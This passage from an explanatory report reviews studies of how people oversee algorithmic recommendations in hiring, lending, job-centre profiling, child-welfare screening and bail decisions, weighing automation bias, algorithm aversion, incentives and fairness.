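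The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary from the unit that ran the study, said that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said instead that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. Both descriptions fit the 55%. Suppose reviewers follow the AI in a share $q$ of their choices and ignore it in the rest, where they pick the recommended applicant half the time by chance. Then

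$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = 0.55,$$

which gives $q = 0.10$. The reviewers behaved as if the AI settled one choice in ten and they ignored it in the other nine, and the proportion was the same for both AIs.

That is still enough to matter. If an AI strongly recommends the man in 1,000 pairs, 550 men and 450 women get the job. The AI's real influence may be a little smaller, because some highly graded applicants would have appealed to reviewers anyway. But its grades still affected choices after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics. (Wilson's participants followed biased advice far more closely, perhaps because their candidates were equally good.)

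Following the AI every time would have paid better:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums by the applicants reviewers hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

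Reviewers without AI picked applicants no better than chance, and neither AI improved reviewers' choices. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to algorithm aversion.

Reviewers may also have had no consistent way of choosing. Among those who worked without AI, the applicants' characteristics, their similarity to the reviewer and the reviewer's stated preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who choose almost at random will also depart from an AI's recommendations almost at random, regardless of their opinion of algorithms.

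### Following biased advice and overriding fair advice

Without AI, reviewers slightly favoured women. The published estimates imply that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The preference came from the human-resources reviewers, while the bankers showed no clear gender bias. For comparison, one step up in the interview score raised an applicant's chances by about 3 percentage points.

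Reviewers also favoured applicants from their own country. By the same estimates, German reviewers chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian reviewers did so about 51% of the time. Italians working alone therefore treated the two nationalities almost equally.

The generic AI graded Germans higher, and Italian reviewers who used it began to favour Germans over Italians, although they knew that it took nationality into account. Human oversight is meant to prevent this kind of failure. The fair AI gave nationality no weight, but German reviewers who used it kept favouring Germans as much as they had without it.

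The results for gender are less clear. With the fair AI, reviewers' preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men, but the researchers' two publications differ on how far. According to the conference paper, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The results section of the full report says that gender discrimination fell, because the AI's preference for men countered the reviewers' preference for women. Male reviewers, at least, switched from favouring women when they worked alone to favouring men when they had the generic AI.

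Opposite biases can therefore hide each other. If an AI favours men and its reviewers favour women, an auditor who looked only at the overall share of women hired might find the results close to equal. The same AI could then produce a large gap in an office whose staff already prefer men.

### Does one bias strengthen the other?

Even a fair AI could in theory make discrimination worse, because better information lets a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this with an argument from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the reviewer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. An AI that predicts quality perfectly shows a gap of 1, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the reviewer has to guess, and may rate her at 8 and him at 5. She then gets the job because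 the reviewer's error outweighs the prejudice.

The experiment found no sign of this. Before seeing any applicants, each reviewer had said how much each characteristic mattered and which type of applicant they preferred. Those preferences predicted their choices about equally well with no AI, with the fair AI and with the generic AI. But this was a weak test of Khan's argument, because the reviewers hardly used the AI, so it had little chance to sharpen their judgment.

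The same finding casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that reviewers followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. If they had done so, reviewers who preferred men would have moved towards men while the others stayed where they were. Stated preferences would then have counted for more in the group using the generic AI than in the other groups, but they didn't. The full report also contradicts itself on nationality, saying in one place that the generic AI moved Italian reviewers more and in another that it moved Germans more.

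A simpler explanation seems to be that the two biases add up. If an AI raises every reviewer's chance of choosing a German by 4 percentage points, a reviewer who would otherwise choose the German 55% of the time does so 59% of the time, and one with no preference goes from 50% to 54%. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the fair AI gave gender no weight and so should have left the preference for women unchanged. Perhaps reviewers paid less attention to gender after the researchers showed them a table that marked it as irrelevant, but the table marked nationality as irrelevant too.

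The European Commission also wanted to know whether people discriminate on purpose, because restrictions suit deliberate discrimination, while better design suits the unintentional kind. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that bias was partly unconscious, because reviewers' own nationality still predicted their choices after the analysis allowed for their stated preferences. But nearly everyone who preferred Italians was Italian, which makes it hard to separate the effect of nationality from that of preference.

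Reviewers were open about much of their bias. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. The researchers may have encouraged these answers, since asking professionals which gender they would favour suggests that gender is an acceptable criterion.

### What reviewers said about their employers

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the reviewers for an hour each and invited them to online workshops, which seven attended. Participants generally thought their job was to represent their employer's point of view. One asked whether the AI should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also said they would follow company instructions that favoured certain people, even if they noticed the AI doing the same.

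A warning about bias can do little to change the decisions of reviewers who think their job is to apply company policy, because they will not treat a discriminatory recommendation as an error if it seems to serve the company. This evidence suggests that employers have to state that equal treatment is part of the job, though a sample of 13 volunteers is too small to establish how many reviewers see their job as applying company policy.

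Participants also wanted to know when they should override the AI's recommendation. One described a workable arrangement in which staff can accept the recommendation, or depart from it if they have a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible. This would cover the loan officer who learned on the phone why an applicant's income had fallen. In general, participants trusted AI most to analyse data, less to guide decisions and least to pick up soft information, and they doubted that it could score an interview. They also wanted to find out whether their past decisions had turned out well.

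Participants asked for better explanations, some of them for reassurance that their own decisions were right. But the explanations in the experiment had misled them. The models could take combinations of characteristics into account, but LIME describes a complicated model as a simple sum of pluses and minuses, so participants assumed that the AI considered each characteristic separately. They thought they were better at seeing how age, education and income fit together, which gave them a bad reason to override the AI. The researchers acknowledge that the format of the explanations encouraged this mistake.

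The researchers also held workshops with 14 experts on AI and fairness and with eight Commission policymakers. The experts doubted that leaving out gender and nationality makes a model fair. A model that relies heavily on income, as the fair lending model did, can still put women at a disadvantage if they earn less. These discussions led to proposals, which the experiment didn't test, to make reviewers give reasons for overrides, to check those overrides for bias, and to audit the final decisions as well as the AI.

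### Small stakes and simple tasks

Reviewers had little to gain from careful work. With the generic AI, a human-resources reviewer who followed every recommendation would have hired someone who did about five more sums, worth roughly 84 cents to the reviewer. A banker who did the same would have gained about 43 cents. A real recruiter has more at stake, since they may have to work with a bad hire for years. Higher stakes might make people study the AI's advice more closely, but might also make people trust their own judgment more.

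The tasks also kept reviewers from adding information the AI lacked, which is the main thing a human reviewer is supposed to do. They saw the same six facts as the AI and could not speak to anyone, so they could only weigh those facts differently. Some of the facts were a poor fit for the job, and human-resources participants questioned, for example, why income should matter. The experiment is therefore good evidence on whether professionals correct a biased recommendation when they have no extra information, but it is poor evidence on whether an interview helps them.

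The models were probably less impressive than they looked. Each predicted whether an applicant was in the top 30%. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, but a model that rejected everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers did not hold back a separate group of applicants for a final test, and reviewers chose among the same 528 people whose data trained the models. With new applicants, ignoring the AI might have hurt reviewers' results less than the table suggests.

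Accuracy matters for the fairness result too, because gender and nationality helped the generic models predict who would do well among these applicants. Reviewers therefore earned the most by following the AI that discriminated, and those who wanted to treat people equally had to give up money to do it. Everyone with the generic AI also received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect. Without it, reviewers might have followed the generic AI more often than the fair one.

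The test was easier than real work in one respect. Few employers are likely to tell staff so bluntly that their software may lead them to discriminate, and the researchers had already removed people who misunderstood the instructions. Reviewers who still absorb a bias under those conditions are unlikely to resist one that nobody has pointed out. The experiment also lasted only 12 choices, with no feedback between them, so it provides little evidence about the automation bias that may develop after months with a system that is usually right.

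Results from actual recruitment are more encouraging. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) describes field experiments on hiring in the technology sector. Evaluators rated women lower than men when they worked without AI, but showing them the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. Only a tool substantially biased against women would have left employers with less gender diversity than they had without it. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that the more recruiters in the Danish data deliberated, the more balanced their lists of men and women became. The Commission's reviewers had little to deliberate about, because they were given only six facts about each applicant.

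## Credit: loan officers who compete with a model or can overrule it

The bankers in the European Commission's experiment had little money at stake and could not speak to the applicants. Studies of commercial lenders offer better evidence, because the loans are real and the staff earn commissions or bonuses. Some lenders have also assigned applications at random, so an algorithm and an underwriter, or two loan officers, get similar cases.

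Even if an algorithm outperforms people who work alone, the break-even rule leaves room for officers who overrule it in the right cases.

### An algorithm against human underwriters

Americans who buy a car on credit often borrow through the dealer, who sends the application to several finance companies. At each company, an underwriter judges the risk, sets the terms and may bid for the loan. The dealer accepts the most profitable bid that the buyer will agree to.

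In 2013, a large American car lender introduced an algorithm that could do the underwriter's whole job. The lender randomly assigned each application to the algorithm or a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

These are relative differences. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the algorithm's earned about 29.1%. The algorithm's loans had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Lenders normally charge more when they expect more defaults, so this combination suggests that the algorithm judged risk better as well as charging more for it.

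One reason is how the lender paid its staff. Underwriters earned a monthly commission and had to outbid three to ten other lenders, according to *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study by Jansen and colleagues. Suppose a bid at 20% interest wins 10 auctions in 100 and earns the company $3,000 per loan, while a bid at 18% wins 13 and earns $2,000 per loan. Over 100 bids, the company makes $30,000 at 20% and $26,000 at 18%. But an underwriter paid $50 per loan makes $500 at 20% and $650 at 18%, and so has a reason to underprice.

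A company rule revealed this incentive. If a high-risk buyer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Underwriters could still offer risky buyers a competitive rate just below that limit, and they approved unusually many loans there. Those borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to their income and more past bankruptcies than the algorithm's borrowers in the same range. Within three years, the underwriters' loans just below the limit defaulted at a rate 8 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. The algorithm's profit advantage was 10.2% overall and about 28% in this range.

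The other reason was that people did much worse on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues defined as those where the borrower's chance of default was hard to predict accurately. The algorithm's results stayed fairly stable on these loans, and the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk ones. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, the algorithm's profit was 4.1 percentage points higher than the underwriters', compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest scores.

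A messy credit history gives underwriters more facts to weigh against each other, though many people would expect borrowers with such histories to need human judgment. According to the online appendix to *Rise of the Machines*, the lender gave its underwriters guidelines that simplified how to price factors such as credit score and income, which may account for some of their disadvantage. Dealers sometimes gave underwriters extra information about a buyer, but this soft information may not have been reliable because dealers wanted the loan to go through.

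*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) studied a small-business lender in China where a machine-learning model also outperformed the loan officers. The officers used fewer of the facts on file than the model and gave more weight to striking ones. But they also used striking facts as red flags to decide where to look for soft information, so a habit that makes people worse at scoring a file can help them choose what to ask.

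The lender in Jansen and colleagues' experiment assigned applications at random, but the researchers could compare only the loans that each side approved and won at auction. The two sides made roughly equal numbers of loans, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they lent to similar people. Another limit is that the experiment ran in years without a recession. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) suggests that car lenders keep human underwriters as a safeguard against shocks missing from a model's training data.

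More importantly, these underwriters worked without the algorithm, so the experiment compares replacements for each other and doesn't test human oversight. (In Europe, the law limits fully automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has applied those limits to credit scores in a case about the German agency SCHUFA.)

### A slider for adjusting the model's recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether people improve on a model when they have more freedom to depart from it. They studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late and recommended a credit limit.

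The researchers randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider on the platform, set initially to the recommended limit, with instructions to move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's score and limit, though they could still lend more or less than it recommended. Departures from the recommended limits increased by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

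Suppliers with the slider did not lend more overall. They moved credit between customers, and their increases were on average much larger than their cuts. Their customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers, but the benefit depended on who the customer was:

| Customers | Credit risk with the slider, compared with no slider |
|---|---|
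| Private firms with no public accounts and no social media | Lower |
| Private firms on social media | No detectable difference |
| Public companies | No detectable difference |
| Customers that several suppliers competed for | Higher, but sales orders grew more |

Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps when only people who deal with a firm know much about it. This advantage apparently disappeared if the firm had a social media account, perhaps because the model could already use what the firm posted. If so, suppliers' knowledge will add something for a smaller share of customers as more firms put information online.

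The result for contested customers is harder to judge. The model predicted only late payment, while the supplier also wanted to sell goods. A supplier who gives a risky customer a higher limit to win an order may be making a sensible trade, but a test of credit risk alone counts it as an error. Costello and colleagues could not observe each supplier's motives, so they can't say how many of these decisions were deliberate.

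The experiment was short, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. Later payment is also better evidence than a later credit score, which is itself a machine's prediction.

### When officers can see the model's reasons

Suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment could adjust the model's output, but the experiment didn't test whether explaining that output would help. Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu tested this in a field experiment on loan applications, *The Power of Disagreement* (2025). Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

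The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's overview of his research, showing the reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had little.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to be right, when the factors behind a recommendation contradicted each other. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper a loan while listing steady sales and a perfect repayment record among its main reasons. An officer with the full file can check whether anything else justifies a refusal, but one with only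 a few facts may be unable to tell a mistake from a pattern the algorithm has learned correctly. This could explain why giving reasons did harm when information was limited.

Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but this did not improve the results. A bank therefore gains little from reviewers who think differently from its model unless they also have some sign of which recommendations are wrong.

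Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that a similar combination helped. Evaluators had fewer defaults than the machine alone only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. With both, they reconsidered their decisions and connected new facts with others they had overlooked, sometimes correcting the machine's mistakes. Gender gaps in their decisions also shrank.

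### Half-hour interviews at a Chinese lender

Loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, can question applicants to learn things that aren't in their files. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the loans the company approved in 2024. The company had relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then began using loan officers again, hiring experienced ones from other institutions.

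The company had two reasons for the change. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition had also pushed the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

Now a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the forms, and the AI combines them with more than 20,000 other variables, including credit records and consumption data. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the case to a loan officer at random. The loan officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

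The officers used their authority. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 approved loans from 24 officers, and in 61% of them the AI had recommended refusal. The officers' terms were also more generous than the AI's:

| Average for approved loans | AI's suggestion | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
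| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers added 1,044 yuan of profit per loan, or about 9%. After adjusting for loan size and limiting extreme values, Chen and colleagues put the average gain at 0.21 yuan per 100 yuan lent. But in about 43% of cases, the officer's changes reduced profit, and the worst losses were larger than the best gains.

Nobody can observe what the company would have earned by following the AI, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. They give an example in which the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower used 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have used half as much under the AI's terms, and estimated the profit at 3,491 yuan. The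 officer's contribution was therefore

$$\frac{5{,}933 - 3{,}491}{100{,}000} = 2.44\%.$$

In this example, the officer earned more because the loan was twice as large. If the company had lent the full 100,000 yuan on the AI's terms, the same method would give a profit of about 6,982 yuan, more than the officer achieved. The calculation leaves out what the company could have earned by lending the other 50,000 yuan to someone else. The officer added value only if the company had money to spare, or if the borrower would not have borrowed as much on the AI's terms.

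Differences in the credit limit explain far more of the officers' estimated contribution than differences in interest rate or term. Chen and colleagues tried assuming that borrowers would use the same amount whatever their limit, as long as the AI's limit allowed it. Under that assumption, most of their results on soft information and behavioural bias lost statistical significance, while those on hometown ties and approval targets held. They consider the assumption unrealistic because borrowers with higher limits borrow more.

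Miao Liu, whose study of loan officers found that a model outperformed them, criticised another assumption in a 2026 discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Chen and colleagues assumed that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller one. But a business that can repay 100,000 yuan may fail because it owes 200,000. In that case the officer's larger loan caused the default, yet the estimate attributes half of the loss to the AI. The method therefore understates the damage from the most harmful overrides. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar results when they examined only loans that never fell more than ten days behind, but that test leaves out the loans Liu was worried about.

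### Soft information and the officers' own problems

Chen and colleagues' comparisons between loans may be more informative than the average gain, because an estimation error that affects all loans equally does not distort the comparisons. To measure soft information, the researchers had assistants sort 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, then used these to train a language model to classify the rest. One officer wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now complete, much as the woman with the van might explain her lost income.

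The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with each feature and other loans, in yuan per 100 yuan lent. The company changed how it evaluated officers on 1 July 2024, so the last two columns separate the loans approved before and after that date.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
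| Officer discussed business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer noted family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
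| Officer was behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan in a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All the full-year differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the variation between loans. The standard deviation of the officers' contribution was 6.16 yuan per 100 yuan lent. Family support, the most valuable kind of soft information, raised the contribution by 7.5% of that standard deviation, while a shared home province lowered it by 16.2% and loans from other lenders lowered it by 23.8%. The twelve features, the month, the industry and the officer together explained only about 3% of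 the variation, so a manager could not use this table to predict whether a particular override would be profitable.

Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less when the borrower came from their home province, even though personal ties can give an officer inside knowledge. They attributed this to favouritism, such as offering a lower interest rate. They also expected loan officers to make poorer decisions on loans from remote areas, because they rarely travelled there to check on the customer officers, who might misrepresent an application to get it approved.

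The company also pressured officers to approve loans by displaying their approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, so everyone could see who was behind. Officers who had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical in the previous week contributed less. The car lender's commissions similarly rewarded staff for closing deals, and in both companies the extra loans reduced profit.

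Chen and colleagues treat two of the features as signs of algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI is better at working out the combined risk when a borrower already has several loans, so officers should defer to it more than usual in those cases. They also think that an officer who requests documents the AI has already processed probably distrusts it. One officer told them that, with more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model". But neither feature measures distrust directly. Officers may find borrowers with several loans difficult to assess, as the car lender's underwriters did with complex cases. Rereading a bank statement may be ordinary diligence. Document requests also no longer had a significant effect when the researchers considered all twelve features together.

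Some of what loan officers add may not require a person. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined bank managers who often changed a scorecard's credit ratings. Fairly simple machine-learning models predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from financial data. The managers gave some weight to the quality of a borrower's management, and their ratings also varied for no apparent reason. A bank could build most of the managers' adjustments into its model. But accurate predictions of the managers' ratings don't show that those ratings were right, so copying them could also make the managers' mistakes permanent.

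Soft information can lose its value too. Lu's *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications, some of them written with the help of language models. When 15–30% of applicants had such help, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without a rise in defaults. When 60–75% had it, the applications sounded alike, and evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve anyone, which made their decisions worse. A live interview may keep its value better than a written statement, because the officer can ask a question the applicant did not prepare for.

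### Paying officers for the quality of their loans

In the first half of 2024, the Chinese lender had no formal evaluation policy. Officers received a salary and a bonus and knew that loan quality mattered, but the lender did not explicitly measure it. From July, its evaluations gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

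Soft information then became more valuable, especially information about family support and business prospects. The value of the other three kinds did not change significantly. The losses linked to shared home provinces and remote areas shrank by about four-fifths, and neither was statistically significant after July. Officers who had to answer for defaults apparently did fewer favours and relied less on unchecked claims.

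But the losses from falling behind on approvals grew, probably because the number of loans still made up half of the evaluation. The effects that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion also became stronger. The European Commission's experiment did not establish how reviewers would respond to higher stakes. At this lender, officers seem to have responded by trusting themselves more, even when the AI was probably better.

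Fatigue also began to matter. Before July, officers contributed no less in the busiest hours of the day (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) than at other times. Afterwards, they contributed 0.60 yuan less per 100 yuan lent in those hours. Careful review may be more tiring than quick approval, so an employer that demands better review without reducing the caseload may lose part of the benefit as staff tire.

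The policy may not have caused all of these changes. Every officer came under it on the same day, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the officers' department from the one that solicits applications, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak cases. The researchers excluded loans that were still being repaid when the data were collected. The sample therefore includes only 7,115 loans from the second half of the year, against 11,375 from the first, and the later loans may have been unusually short.

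### Profit and the people who were refused

A decision that is profitable for the lender can still be unfair to the applicant. Part of the car lender's gain came from charging higher interest to people with poor credit, who were already paying about 19% on average. The algorithm may have priced their risk correctly, but profit figures don't show whether a given borrower could have got the same loan for less.

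A loan can also be profitable and still cause the borrower hardship. When borrowers fall far behind, the Chinese lender may contact their relatives, acquaintances and business partners to put social pressure on them. China has no general personal bankruptcy, and the company usually recovers at least the amount it lent. If a shopkeeper repays because the lender embarrassed him in front of his family, the officer who approved the loan may still have added profit.

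Even useful soft information can favour some applicants unfairly. Officers added more profit when a borrower had supportive relatives or a referral from an existing client. An equally reliable shopkeeper with no children or connections may look worse in the interview, and researchers measuring profit will not count that as a mistake.

Reviewers whose pay depends on profit may also avoid finding out that a model discriminates. In Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrower's race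 and sex were hidden. Staff may therefore not look at the explanations a lender offers if it pays them only for repayment.

Fairness and profit do not always conflict. Lu's overview also describes a study of evaluators at a small-loan platform who favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about borrowers. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and raised the platform's profits.

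Studies offer much less evidence on people whom lenders wrongly refuse. Jansen and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, so they could not tell whether the algorithm or the underwriters turned away more people who would have repaid. In the study by Costello and colleagues, suppliers used the slider to raise limits for customers they thought the model had underrated, and payment improved among the most opaque firms. This suggests that some of those customers deserved more credit, but the measure covers each supplier's whole portfolio and does not count wrongful refusals.

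At the Chinese lender, about 11,000 of the loans in the sample went to applicants whom the AI had recommended refusing. Those loans earned less than the ones that both the officers and the AI favoured, but the AI alone would have refused many of the borrowers. Nobody can check the applications that were refused, because China's privacy law bars the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely reject anyone the AI approves. If so, both the officer and the AI turned down nearly all the applicants missing from the data, some of whom might have repaid.

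Liu points out that this gap could also exaggerate the value of soft information. If officers approve a doubtful applicant only when the interview goes well, the data include the cases where family support seemed convincing and leave out those where it did not. He suggests that the company publish the number of applicants the AI approved but officers rejected. If they made up less than 5% of cases, he would not worry much, but at 20–30% the results would need stronger caveats.

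Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment provides the most direct evidence, because it measured correct refusals as well as correct approvals. Lu told ASU News that evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer qualified borrowers and did not approve significantly more people who later defaulted.

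## Public agencies and courts: officials who may overrule a risk score

Public officials who work with risk scores seldom have a measure of success as clear as the Chinese lender's profits, though many can overrule the score. Job counsellors in Poland were reluctant to do so. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania often overruled the score, and did so more often when it was wrong. Bail judges in one American city overruled it in almost a fifth of cases, and most of them chose no better than chance.

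### Counsellors in Polish job centres

Polish software sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on an interview that a counsellor held with each person at a computer. The category determined which kinds of help the person could get, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third category, which reduced their chances of getting help.

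In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the software's category even when they were critical of the algorithm. They point to working conditions, local management, an ambiguous policy and electronic surveillance. Supervisors can easily spot a changed category and ask about it, so a counsellor who leaves a doubtful category alone saves time and avoids having to defend a change.

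Some counsellors worked around the software without openly correcting it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), an earlier article by the same researchers, describes how counsellors asked open questions in interviews and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list. The ministry advised them to hide this list from the client. A counsellor who expected the software to put the client in the wrong category could have picked a different answer. The records would then show no override, even though the counsellor had changed the result.

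A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that counsellors agreed with the software, or even that they were rubber-stamping its scores. The ministry also can't learn from hidden corrections, and clients can't challenge them. Clients already knew little about how they were scored. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the scoring rules became public only after a court judgment.

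### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

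For a time, some of these scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values, so the model could treat a family with a record as one without. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but the exceptions allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. The researchers studied 11,802 referrals, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

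| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| All calls the tool flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Calls the tool flagged by mistake | 57% |

Screeners were good at avoiding errors of omission. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as many calls as when the same score was correct. This held even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at avoiding errors of commission. They closed 43% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged calls. Except at the highest scores, they hardly distinguished inflated scores from correct ones.

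In these comparisons, the corrected score counts as the right answer, but it is only another prediction. Whether families were offered services after an investigation is better evidence. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, and to 15% of the others. The screeners had picked out families who social workers also judged to need help.

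The tool influenced which calls screeners investigated. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the calls it flagged. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The screeners could do this because they had information that the fault had not affected. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the records themselves.

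Screeners apparently never noticed that the software was broken. They didn't need to, because they formed their own view of a family and acted on it when it differed from the score. This makes Allegheny a leading example of review that worked, since trained staff corrected a real fault on the job using independent evidence and their authority to act on it.

But the fault was unusually easy to correct, because the model had lost information that the screener still had. If the model has a family's full history and still predicts wrongly, the records give the screener no advantage, and only the call can help them catch the error. The study also can't show how staff hired after 2016 would perform, since they have never worked without a score.

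### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky's bail courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. A common condition is money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that most of these tools add up points for facts such as age and past convictions, and that few use machine learning. It cites a review of six pretrial tools that found accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one defendant will get into trouble and another will not, such a tool gives the first a higher score roughly two times in three, which leaves many errors that a judge with good information could correct.

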